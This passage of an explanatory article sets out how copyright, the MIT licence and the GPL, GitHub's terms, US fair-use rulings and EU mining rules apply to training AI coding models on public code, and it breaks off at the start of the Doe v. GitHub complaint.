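# Reusing uploaded code in AI: training, generated code and software licences

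## What happens to code after it is uploaded, and what a licence controls

Source code is the text of a computer program as programmers write and edit it. Programmers post a great deal of it publicly on hosting sites so that other people can read it, use it and send back improvements. The largest of these sites is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each project there has its own folder, called a repository. Much of this code carries a licence, in which the copyright owner permits others to copy, change or distribute the code on stated conditions.

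In the 2020s companies began to use the same public code to build coding models, which are AI systems that write code on request. The current version of the GPL, one of the main licences, dates from 2007, well before such systems existed. Programmers and companies now disagree about how the GPL and other licences apply to coding models.

### What copyright covers in a program

In the United States, copyright covers original works fixed in a lasting form, including computer programs. A work does not have to be novel or ingenious to qualify. The federal copyright statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, does not protect any idea, procedure, system or method of operation, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* page adds program logic and algorithms to that list. Copyright therefore protects the way a programmer wrote the code but does not stop others from copying what it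 does.

Suppose a programmer, Ruth, writes this function in the language Python. It turns a duration such as "1h30m" into seconds, here 5,400.

```python
def to_seconds(text):
    units = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    total, number = 0, ""
    for char in text:
        if char.isdigit():
            number += char
        else:
            total += int(number) * units[char]
            number = ""
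    return total
```

Anyone may write a function that reads through the text, collects digits and multiplies them by the length of the unit. Ruth can own only the wording, meaning these names and this arrangement of the steps. In ten lines, the wording is hard to separate from the method. A court might find that most of her code simply follows from the method, in which case she owns very little. The same doubt applies to many of the short snippets that AI tools suggest. The rest of the example assumes that enough of the wording is hers for copyright to apply.

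Her rights also cover derivative works. The U.S. Code defines a derivative work as one based on one or more earlier works, including translations, abridgments and any other form in which someone may recast or adapt a work. Someone who translates Ruth's ten lines statement by statement into another programming language is probably making a derivative work and needs her permission, but a programmer who knows only what the function does can write a new one without making a derivative work.

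According to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, an author who posts code without a licence keeps all rights in it, and nobody else may reproduce it, distribute it or build on it. Other GitHub users may still view a public repository and "fork" it, which means making their own copy within the site, because every user agrees to this in the site's terms. *No License*, a page in GitHub's guide to choosing licences, warns that this does not give them permission to use the code for any purpose. The page adds that each contributor holds copyright in what they add, so once other people have contributed to an unlicensed project, even its founder may lack permission to copy the whole.

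### One function under two licences

Ruth wants people to use her function, so she adds a licence file containing the *MIT License*. Piet copies the function's ten lines into a commercial calendar app he is building. His only duty is to include Ruth's copyright notice and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions" of her software. He may change the function, sell the app, keep his source code secret and put his own terms on the result. Licences that allow almost any reuse on this one condition are called permissive licences.

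Attribution means keeping the author's name, notice and licence text with the code. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, a lawsuit that programmers brought against GitHub, Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI, Circuit Judge Miller (2026) calls it one of the most common conditions in open-source licences. If Piet removes the notice, he loses the licence's permission, as if he had never had a licence. However, the MIT text does not define "substantial". If Ruth's repository contains only this function, Piet has copied all of it, but if the function is one of a thousand in a large library, he could at least argue that ten lines are not a substantial portion.

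If Ruth had chosen the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (2007), the GPL, Piet's duties would depend on whether anyone else got a copy. As long as he kept the app to himself, he could use and change the function without conditions. He could also run the app on his own server and let customers use it over the internet, because that is not "conveying" the program, the GPL's term for letting other people make or receive copies.

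Once he ships the app, a good deal follows. He must:

- license the entire app, his own code included, under the GPL to everyone who comes into possession of a copy;
- supply the source code along with the finished program, or offer it in one of the ways that the licence lists;
- keep Ruth's notices, include the licence text, and state prominently that he changed her work and when.

Piet may charge any price for a copy, but he may not charge a royalty for the rights that come with it, so any customer can pass the app on for free. He also can't satisfy the GPL by publishing only the ten lines, because the condition covers the whole program that contains them. It does not cover a separate, independent program that is merely stored on the same disk. If Piet breaks these conditions, his permission ends. He regains it permanently if this is his first violation of Ruth's licence and he corrects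 it within 30 days of her notice.

A copyleft licence requires distributed modified versions to stay under the same terms. The LGPL is a milder copyleft licence, written mainly for libraries. A closed program may use an LGPL library, but changes to the library itself must stay open.

Both licences work by giving permission, so their conditions can control only uses that need permission. The GPL defines "modify" as copying or adapting a work "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", and it acknowledges fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. If the law already lets everyone use code in a certain way, Ruth cannot forbid that use by choosing a stricter licence. Whether an AI company has broken the GPL therefore depends on copyright law as well as the licence's text.

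### From upload to suggestion

When Ruth uploads the file to a public GitHub repository, she gives two permissions, one to everybody through the licence she picked and another through GitHub's terms of service. Under the version of the terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, she still owns her code, but she allows GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, to store, copy and analyse it and train AI models on it without paying her. She also waives her right to be credited as the author, as far as they need this to use the permission. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes the passage on AI as a clarification and stresses that ownership has not changed.

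This grant is the same whether Ruth's repository carries the MIT licence or the GPL. The choice of licence may therefore matter less for GitHub's own models than many programmers suppose, at least where the code's author personally accepted the current terms. It matters more if Piet posted Ruth's function, because he cannot grant rights he does not hold, and the terms exclude other people's underlying code from the definition of a user's content. The licence also matters for older models, since GitHub's first ones predate the 2026 wording.

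A company that wants to train a model then copies public code in bulk. GitHub's terms do not restrict outsiders' lawful access to public repositories, but if a company with 700 million or more monthly users gathers GitHub code for a commercial AI system, it gives up any terms of its own that would stop GitHub from gathering the company's public data in return.

According to Miller's summary of the programmers' complaint, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot was trained on billions of lines of code, including "all available public GitHub repositories". GitHub says, less specifically, that it built its initial models from publicly available data and hand-crafted samples.

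Ruth's file is now one of millions in the training data, the text and code from which software computes the model's parameters. These are the numbers that determine the model's predictions. The training software cuts each file into short pieces and feeds a sequence of them into the model, which computes the probability of each possible next piece. The software compares this prediction with the actual next piece, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. In Ruth's file, for example, the piece after `for char in` is `text`.

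Over billions of lines, these small adjustments add up to general patterns, such as how a loop usually looks or that the number 3600 often appears near the letter "h". The finished model is a very large set of numbers and does not store Ruth's function as a file alongside her licence. Even so, a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data exactly or almost exactly, which researchers call memorization.

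Months later Lena, who has never heard of Ruth, types `def to_seconds(` into her editor. The model computes a likely continuation from the text around her cursor. She may get a function that does the same job but is written differently, and Ruth has no claim on that. She may get an exact copy of Ruth's ten lines, including the variable names, with no notice or licence attached. Or she may get ten lines so common that hundreds of people had already written them. Lena cannot tell which of these she has from the suggestion alone.

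If the lines are Ruth's, Lena could have the same obligations as Piet. The MIT licence could require her to include a notice, and the GPL could require her to provide the source code of her whole program once she distributes it. GitHub warns in its terms that output may resemble training data or fall under open-source terms, and it makes the user responsible for working out whether she needs a licence.

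### Code in a prompt

Code can also reach a model without any training. Piet pastes Ruth's function into a chat window and asks why it returns 0 for the input "90". (It adds a number to the total only when it meets a unit letter.) The model uses the ten lines as input to compute a reply, but its parameters don't change. If Piet opens a new conversation without the code, the model retains nothing from the old one. Training on the function would slightly change the parameters used for every later answer, to every user.

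A supplier can keep the code that people send to a coding tool and use it to train models. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on interaction data, meaning what a coding tool collects while people use it, from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless the user opts out. The Business and Enterprise plans are excluded. The data can include prompts, the code around the cursor, suggestions that the user accepted or edited, comments, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub may share it with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. GitHub justifies the policy by citing an earlier trial with data from Microsoft employees, after which programmers accepted more of the suggestions in several languages, but it gives no figures.

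GitHub's promise not to train on private repositories "at rest" covers only code in storage. Copilot also processes private code while its owner is working on it, and those snippets count as interaction data, so they can still enter a training set.

The opt-out covers only prompts and suggestions and does not affect the permission to train on public repositories. It is also controlled by the person typing. When Piet pastes in Ruth's function, whether GitHub keeps it for training depends on his plan and settings, and Ruth has no say in either.

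### What people disagree about

A programmer who objects to AI companies "using my code" may mean several things. One is training, where the question is whether the company needed permission to copy the code and compute parameters from it. Another is prompting, where the question is what code a user may give to a supplier and what the supplier may keep. People also argue about output that resembles existing code, and whether the original licence still applies to it.

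The last dispute is over using AI to rewrite whole programs. Someone gives a model a GPL program, asks for a new one that behaves the same way, and publishes the result under the MIT licence. Programmers have long done this by hand through clean-room rewrites, in which people who have never seen the old code work from a description of what it does. A model, by contrast, may well have processed the old code in training. These disputes could have different outcomes even for the same ten lines of code, since a court could accept training on them and still find that a word-for-word suggestion infringes.

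Objectors say that they gave permission to use their code on certain conditions, and that AI companies used it without meeting them. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* complain that Copilot can repeat their work almost verbatim while leaving out the names, notices and licence terms they published with it. Programmers who chose copyleft licences could lose more than credit, because a company could use their code in a closed product and share nothing back.

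Defenders of training on uploaded code argue that a model mostly learns methods and patterns, which copyright does not protect, and that the law permits some copying regardless of the licence. GitHub adds that training on real use improves the tool for all its users and is established industry practice.

The objectors' case looks strongest when the model reproduces Ruth's ten lines unchanged, and the defenders' case looks strongest when it reproduces only her method. Neither argument settles whether the code could be copied at the collection stage, before the model produces anything. The MIT licence and the GPL both grant a right to copy, and neither mentions training. If the law allows that copying without a licence, their conditions don't apply to it.

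## Deciding whether public code may be used to train a model

A company that wants to train a model on Ruth's repository can look for permission in her licence or in the hosting site's terms. If neither gives permission, the company needs an exception in copyright law. The United States has fair use, a broad standard that judges apply case by case. The European Union has a narrower written exception that copyright owners can opt out of.

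### What the licences permit

The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains the software "deal in" it "without restriction", including by copying and modifying it, which is broad enough to cover the copying that training requires. Its condition is harder to apply, because it requires copies to include Ruth's notice and does not limit this to copies that the company gives to other people. A company that downloads whole repositories, including their licence files, probably meets the condition while it stores them. It may not if it strips out comments and licence headers to save space, or cuts the files into pieces and shuffles them. A missing notice on a private server would do Ruth little harm, but the company could still lose its permission to use the code.

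The GPL restricts distribution more than the MIT licence does, but it is more generous about private copying. Version 3 lets people make, run and "propagate" works "without conditions", as long as they do not convey them to others and their licence remains in force. Propagating means doing almost anything that would otherwise need the owner's permission. So a company that copies Ruth's GPL library onto its own servers and trains a model there without passing the library on seems to stay within the licence. Her conditions start to matter when the company distributes something that contains her code, such as a copy of the training data or a suggestion that repeats her function. Version 2 of the GPL, which still governs the Linux kernel, has no equally clear sentence about private copies, so the argument is weaker for code under that version.

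Both readings assume that whoever added the licence file had the right to license everything in the repository. A company that copies millions of repositories can't check this by hand. If a repository has no licence, its owner has given outside companies no permission to train on it.

### What GitHub's terms permit

GitHub's current terms let the company and its affiliates copy whatever a user uploads as needed "to provide, develop, and improve the Service, including by training AI Features". The terms also allow copying for "training, developing, and improving artificial intelligence and machine learning models" that belong to the affiliates.

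ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares this clause with the November 2020 clause it replaced. The old clause let GitHub store, parse and display content, and make incidental copies, to provide the service and improve it over time. It barred GitHub from selling the content or using it "outside of our provision of the Service", with an exception for an archiving programme. The new clause drops both limits and adds that AI training does not count as a sale.

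GitHub calls the change a clarification. That is plausible for its coding assistant, Copilot, because training it arguably counts as improving the service. It is much less plausible for models that Microsoft builds for its own products. The 2020 terms counted affiliates as part of "GitHub", but gave all of them the same limited right.

The clause also has limits that are easy to miss:

- It benefits only GitHub and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that are under common control with it. The terms define control as more than 50% ownership or the right to direct a company's management. OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a minority stake, therefore appears to get nothing from it.
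- It gives outsiders no permission to train. The separate sentence that leaves their "lawful access" unrestricted only removes a contractual obstacle, and copyright law still determines whether the access is lawful.
- GitHub treats continued use of the site after a notice period as agreement to new terms. A developer who abandoned an account in 2023 could argue that she never accepted the 2026 wording.
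- The permission ends when the user removes the content, unless someone has forked it. The terms do not mention models that GitHub has already trained, so deleting a repository probably does nothing about those.

The training clause covers all of a user's content without distinguishing public from private repositories. In a separate section, GitHub promises not to use the contents of private repositories "to develop or improve the Service" unless the user enters them into an AI feature. Read narrowly, that promise does not cover the affiliates' own models. GitHub closes most of this gap in its announcement of the new terms, where it says that it does not train AI models on stored private code, without limiting the statement to developing or improving the Service.

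*Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that members of Codeberg, a non-profit code host, voted in July 2026 for a statement that Codeberg will not train generative AI on its users' code. The statement binds only Codeberg. An AI company that copies a public repository from Codeberg still needs a licence or an exception, as it would on GitHub.

### Fair use and the four factors

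Fair use matters when a company has no permission or has broken a licence's conditions. The US copyright statute lists four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges weigh them together, and a company can win even if some of them don't favour it.

The leading case on software is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines from Oracle's Java SE software platform so that programmers who already knew Java could easily write apps for Android phones. The copied lines were "declaring code", which names the tasks a programmer can call on and organises them into groups. Google wrote its own "implementing code", which carries out the tasks. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected the copied lines, and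 held that Google's copying was fair use.

Three later rulings concern AI. In June 2025 two federal trial judges in California, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, each found that training language models on books was fair use in the case before him. Then on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. None of the cases involved source code, so applying them to Ruth's repository takes some guesswork.

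When courts consider the purpose of a use, they ask above all whether it is transformative, meaning that it "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". Google's use qualified because it took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new kind of device. Alsup called the training of Anthropic's Claude models "exceedingly transformative" in a summary reproduced by the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Chhabria likewise found Meta's use highly transformative.

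Whether a coding model uses code for a different purpose depends largely on how generally a judge describes the purpose. There is a good argument that it does, since the model writes new code for tasks that the original programmers never thought of, and "learning how programmers write code" sounds transformative. But Ruth wrote her function so that people could convert durations to seconds, and the model writes one for Lena so that she can do the same. If the judge describes the purpose as "supplying a working function to a programmer", it sounds like what Ruth was already doing.

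AI companies can also point to older cases about copying code to make a different product. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied and disassembled Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and a federal appeals court held that this was fair use. Accolade had no other way to reach the functional details, which copyright does not protect. The precedent gives AI companies only limited support, because anyone can read the ideas in a public repository without training a model on it.

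**Nature of the work.** This factor favoured Google for reasons that only partly apply to Ruth. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the declaring code was closely tied to unprotected ideas about how to organise tasks, and that much of its value came from the effort programmers had put into learning it. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision notes that this put the code further than most programs "from the core of copyright". Ruth's ten lines are implementing code, which the Court distinguished from the declaring code Google copied.

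Even so, the Court stressed that programs always serve a functional purpose, and it gave fair use an important role in limiting software copyright. Alsup and Chhabria both counted this factor against the AI companies because the works were expressive books. A company that trains on code should do better on it than Anthropic and Meta did.

Judges consider how much was copied and whether that amount was reasonable for the purpose. Google copied 11,500 lines, or 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the Java interface. A company that trains a model usually copies entire files, and often entire repositories. Both California judges nevertheless accepted the copying of whole books because they found the amount reasonable for training.

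Judges also look at how much of the work reaches the public. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial court in the ROSS case counted this factor in the start-up's favour because none of the copied text appeared in its final output. A coding model's tendency to repeat its training data therefore matters even when the lawsuit is about training. In *Kadrey*, the experts could not get Meta's model to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

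Microsoft made a similar argument in September 2026, in the suits that authors and news publishers have brought against it and OpenAI in New York. The suits were still pending in November. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 matching responses in 8.2 million conversations with Copilot, and none for 202 of the 212 books at issue. This is limited reassurance, because very few of those conversations can have included a request for text from one of the 212 books. It is even less reassuring for code, because a programmer who types the first line of a well-known function is in effect asking for the rest of it.

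Courts have disagreed most about the **market effect** factor. The simplest harm is substitution, where people use the copy in place of the original. The Supreme Court found that Android did not replace Java SE, whereas ROSS set out to replace Westlaw. A model that reproduces a library's functions on request could substitute for the library, while one that only learned general patterns from it probably doesn't.

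Owners also complain that they lose the fees an AI company would have paid for a training licence. The trial court in the ROSS case accepted this argument, holding that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not the owner had entered that market (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup accepted that such a market might develop but ruled that it was not one "the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", according to another law firm, Kilpatrick Townsend. Chhabria also rejected the argument, because it is circular: an owner can charge for training only if the law already requires permission for it.

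Programmers who give their code away would struggle to prove lost fees. The exception is a business that offers a library free under the GPL and sells commercial licences to customers who don't want to share their own code. If a model lets those customers avoid paying, the business has a loss it can measure.

Chhabria was more interested in dilution, where a model floods the market with works that compete with the originals without copying them. He thought this would often defeat a fair use defence, and ruled for Meta largely because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of it. Alsup rejected the idea, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. For code, dilution could mean that programmers stop using small libraries because a model will write the ten lines they need. A maintainer would have to show what she lost, and it is harder to put a dollar value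 on lost users of a free library than on lost book sales.

The source of the copies may matter as much as any of this. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes how Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from another in 2022. He ruled that training was fair but that keeping these copies as a permanent library was not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI lawsuits, quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even when the copies go straight into training, though he did not need to decide the case on that ground. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and The Rio Times reported in November 2026 that the settlement had received final approval in July. A company that downloads public repositories from GitHub is in a better position, because their owners chose to make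 them available to read. Training on leaked code looks much more like Anthropic's use of pirated books.

### How far the ROSS ruling reaches

The Westlaw material consisted of headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's decision. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. ROSS trained its program on the memos to match passages to questions. When a lawyer typed in a question, the program returned passages from judgments, which are free of copyright.

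Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete with it directly. It advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms switched. Midway through the case, the parties had asked the appeals court to review a partial judgment over 2,243 headnotes. The court upheld that judgment, but its ruling did not end the whole lawsuit.

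Montgomery-Reeves also noted that ROSS's AI was not generative, meaning that it "would not create any new expression". The argument that generative AI is transformative depends largely on the new text or code it produces. ROSS could claim only to have built a better search tool, and Westlaw was also a search tool. A court can therefore accept the ROSS ruling and still find for the AI company in a case about a coding model.

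The distinction can also help programmers, because ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, while users of a coding model may see Ruth's function word for word. In that respect, her complaint is stronger than Westlaw's. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) sides with rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

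The less noticed part of the ruling, on originality, may matter more for code. ROSS argued that the headnotes were not original enough for copyright. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language and try to keep each note under 800 characters, yet the judges found a "creative spark" in the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Short functions are an obvious candidate. If courts apply the doctrine as sparingly to code as the Third Circuit did to headnotes, more ten-line functions will be protected than programmers would expect.

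The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress but does not decide cases, released a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. The Office thought that training for research, or for a closed system that cannot replace the original works, was likely to be fair use. But it thought that commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing expressive content went beyond the established limits of fair use, especially when the company got the works illegally. It also accepted dilution as a kind of market harm.

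Together, these authorities give a company a good but uncertain defence if it trains on lawfully accessible public code and takes real steps to prevent verbatim output. The defence weakens if the model often repeats distinctive code, and weakens further if the company sells the result as a replacement for the product it copied.

### The EU exception and how owners switch it off

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It expressly covers computer programs. Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations. Copyright owners cannot override it,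 but it does not list the rights in computer programs among those it covers. A university that trains a model on source code may therefore have to rely on Article 4.

Article 4 stops applying if the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work "in an appropriate manner". The directive's example for material online is a reservation made by machine-readable means. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The website stated in ordinary English that automated downloading was prohibited. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg held that this was not a valid reservation, because Kneschke had not shown that software could have interpreted such a sentence in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal. Current language models can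 interpret such a sentence, so the same words might count as machine-readable today.

An owner who publishes code without a licence keeps all her rights, but an EU court would probably not treat the missing licence as a reservation against text and data mining. The MIT licence and the GPL don't mention mining, so applying one of them probably isn't a reservation either.

If Ruth does reserve her rights, a company can no longer rely on the Article 4 exception and needs her permission. For a novel, that usually means no training without a contract. But Ruth has already given everyone permission to copy her code under the GPL, so the company could rely on that licence instead. Unlike the exception, the GPL has attribution and share-alike conditions, so a reservation at least forces the company to accept her licence's conditions. How much that achieves depends on whether any of them apply before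 the company distributes something. A reservation also doesn't affect the separate permission Ruth gave GitHub when she accepted its terms.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations of rights, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Both duties also apply to makers of open-source models. Under the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, even though EU copyright law does not normally govern copying on a server in the United States.

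Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the duties don't entitle Ruth to a licence fee. In the official template for the summary, a company lists the main web domains it copied from, so she might learn that it used GitHub but not whether it used her repository.

Judges have also had to decide whether the exception covers what remains in the model after training. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models' parameters contained copies of them. The court reasoned that Article 4 allows copying for analysis, but that storing the lyrics in a model is not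 analysis, so OpenAI needed permission. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. It held that a model which does not store the pictures it was trained on is not an "infringing copy" of them under British law. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, and the Munich court had evidence of lyrics being reproduced almost intact. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google* should carry more authority than either decision. A Hungarian court referred that case in 2025, asking whether training a chatbot involves reproduction and whether the mining exception covers it.

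Under the Munich court's reasoning, code that appears in thousands of repositories is most at risk, because repetition makes memorization more likely. A GPL function that hundreds of projects have copied is more at risk than a function in Ruth's little-known library.

### Whether copyleft reaches the model

Some supporters of copyleft argue that a model trained on GPL code is a derivative work of that code, so anyone who distributes the model must release it under the GPL. They can point to the statute's broad definition of a derivative work. Training automatically turns code into parameters, much as compiling turns source code into processor instructions, and a compiled GPL program is still under the GPL even though it looks nothing like the original text. The argument also fits the purpose of copyleft, which is to stop people from building closed products on shared code.

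The comparison with compiling fails because a compiled program does what its source code does, and a specialist can trace its instructions back to particular statements. After training on billions of lines, most individual files have no such counterpart in the model's parameters. A table of how often each word appears in a thousand GPL programs is also computed from them automatically, but few people would call it a derivative work. Chhabria took this view in an early ruling in *Kadrey* in 2023, when he dismissed as "nonsensical" the claim that Meta's models were adaptations of the plaintiffs' books.

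The copyleft theory is much more convincing for code a model has memorized than for everything else it processed. If a model can reproduce a GPL function exactly, its parameters in some sense contain that function, as the Munich court found for song lyrics. The Copyright Office's 2025 report also accepts that a model's parameters may be copies of works it has memorized.

Even then, the theory's supporters have more to prove. Fair use limits the right to make derivative works as well as the right to copy, so in the United States a company that wins on fair use has no obligations under the GPL. The company must also have conveyed the model, and keeping the parameters on its own servers while selling access over the internet does not count as conveying under the GPL. A related licence, the AGPL, requires people who run a modified program on a server to offer its source code to remote users,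 but its wording would be awkward to apply to a language model. The theory therefore has the greatest effect on the companies that already share the most, by publishing their parameters for anyone to download.

It is also unclear what complying with the GPL would require. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, which for a model might mean the parameters alone or also the training data and the software that processed it. The training data will also contain code under conflicting licences, such as programs that allow only version 2 of the GPL and programs that allow only version 3, so no single licence could satisfy them all. Supporters can fairly answer that a company that combines incompatible code has created its own problem, but a court would usually award damages or order the company to stop distributing the model, and neither remedy puts the model under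 the GPL.

### Three repositories

Suppose a company called Orlo is building a coding model that it will offer only as an online service. Orlo has no connection with GitHub, but it is considering three repositories there: a library that Ruth wrote alone and published under version 3 of the GPL, a public project that Piet posted without a licence, and a private repository belonging to Lena.

Orlo can argue that it has permission to copy Ruth's library, since the GPL allows private copying without conditions. In the United States, it can also raise fair use as a defence. If it does the copying in the EU, it can rely on Article 4 unless Ruth has reserved her rights, in which case it can still rely on the GPL. Its main legal risk comes after this copying. If the model outputs Ruth's code to a customer, Orlo may have conveyed part of her library without the notices and source code that the GPL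 requires. A German court might also find that the model's parameters contain a copy of any code it has memorized.

Piet has not licensed his project, and GitHub's terms do not help Orlo because he wants to copy it outside the site. In the United States, the copying is therefore lawful only if it is fair use. Orlo's position may be more secure in the EU, where Article 4 permits the copying without a licence because the project is lawfully accessible and Piet has not reserved his rights. If Piet adds a valid reservation before Orlo copies the project, Orlo has to leave it out or ask him for permission.

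Lena's repository should be off limits in both places. Orlo could get it only through a leak, a stolen password or a careless employee, and without lawful access Article 4 does not apply. American courts are less willing to find fair use when the work is unpublished, and Alsup's treatment of pirated books suggests how a judge might react to stolen code. Orlo could also face claims for trade secret theft and unauthorised computer access, whatever a court decided about copyright.

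The answers are different for GitHub. Its terms allow it to train on both Ruth's library and Piet's project, provided that both users accepted the 2026 version and own what they uploaded. Withholding a licence does not protect Piet's project here. GitHub has promised not to train on code stored in private repositories, which includes Lena's, but its separate policy on interaction data covers what she sends to Copilot while working on that code.

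## Bringing a legal claim over code a model was trained on

Suppose Orlo's model gives Ruth's ten lines to Lena without the notice, and Ruth wants to sue Orlo in the United States. She could claim that Orlo infringed her copyright, that it removed her notice, or that it broke her licence as a contract. If she were suing GitHub, she could also rely on what its terms promise her. These claims require different proof and can lead to very different awards. The main test of them so far is *Doe v. GitHub*, which began in 2022 and is still unfinished.

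### Copyright infringement and registration

To prove infringement, Ruth must show that she owns a valid copyright and that Orlo copied protected expression from her code. If Orlo's training data contains her repository, the copying in training is simple to prove, and the dispute is then over whether her licence or fair use excuses it. Her claim over output is harder to prove because she has to show that Lena's ten lines came from her code and not from common practice. An odd variable name or an unusual bug that appears in both versions would help.

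Orlo could also answer that Lena made the copy. In a lawsuit that music publishers brought over song lyrics, Anthropic similarly argues that users, rather than the company, supply the "volitional conduct" behind any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The argument seems weaker for a coding tool, where the user may type half a line without knowing whose code the tool will produce.

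Ruth must also register a work of US origin with the U.S. Copyright Office before she can sue over it, which few programmers do for code they give away. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that a copyright owner can sue only after the Office has acted on the application.

Registering late can also reduce the money Ruth recovers. A court can award statutory damages without proof of loss. The law sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Ruth can get them, and her lawyers' fees, only if she registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the code. If she registers after finding her function in Lena's editor, she has to prove her actual losses or Orlo's profits from the infringement. For ten lines of free code, either sum may be close to nothing. She could still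 ask for an injunction, a court order that would make Orlo stop.

### Conditions and promises: *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

Infringement also depends on what kind of licence term Orlo broke. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who copies the code without meeting it infringes. Breaking a promise leaves the permission in place, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and an author who charged nothing will struggle to show one.

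*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading US decision on this difference in open-source licences. Robert Jacobsen ran a project to write free software for controlling model trains. He published it under the Artistic License, which let others change and distribute the files "provided that" they kept certain notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any reference to the licence. The trial judge treated the licence terms as mere promises and refused an injunction.

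The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. The licence called its terms conditions and used the phrase "provided that", which usually introduces a condition under California contract law. The judges also recognised that free software authors can have an economic interest in these terms, since credit builds a reputation and attracts people who improve the code. They sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider the injunction. He refused it again because Jacobsen had not shown enough likely harm. The parties settled in 2010, with Katzer agreeing to pay $100,000.

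The MIT licence grants permission "subject to the following conditions", and the GPL allows distribution of modified versions "provided that you also meet all of these conditions". Both licences should therefore count as conditional under *Jacobsen*. This matters to an infringement claim only if Orlo's copying was not fair use.

### Removing the author's notice

Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law passed in 1998, forbids people to intentionally remove or alter copyright management information, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it, without permission from the owner or the law. The term covers the title, the names of the author and owner, and the terms of use that accompany a work, so it includes an ordinary licence header.

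Ruth must show two things about Orlo's state of mind: that it removed the header intentionally, and that it knew or had reasonable grounds to know that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. A company that deletes headers only to save disk space could meet the first requirement but not the second.

But a section 1202 claim has advantages for someone in Ruth's position. Most courts do not require copyright registration, and statutory damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Those damages can grow with every copy, whereas ordinary copyright damages are counted per work, however many people receive a copy.

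### The complaint in *Doe v. GitHub*

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. Their lawyers were Matthew Butterick, who is also a programmer, and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm. The programmers sought to represent everyone whose licensed code the companies had used in the same way.

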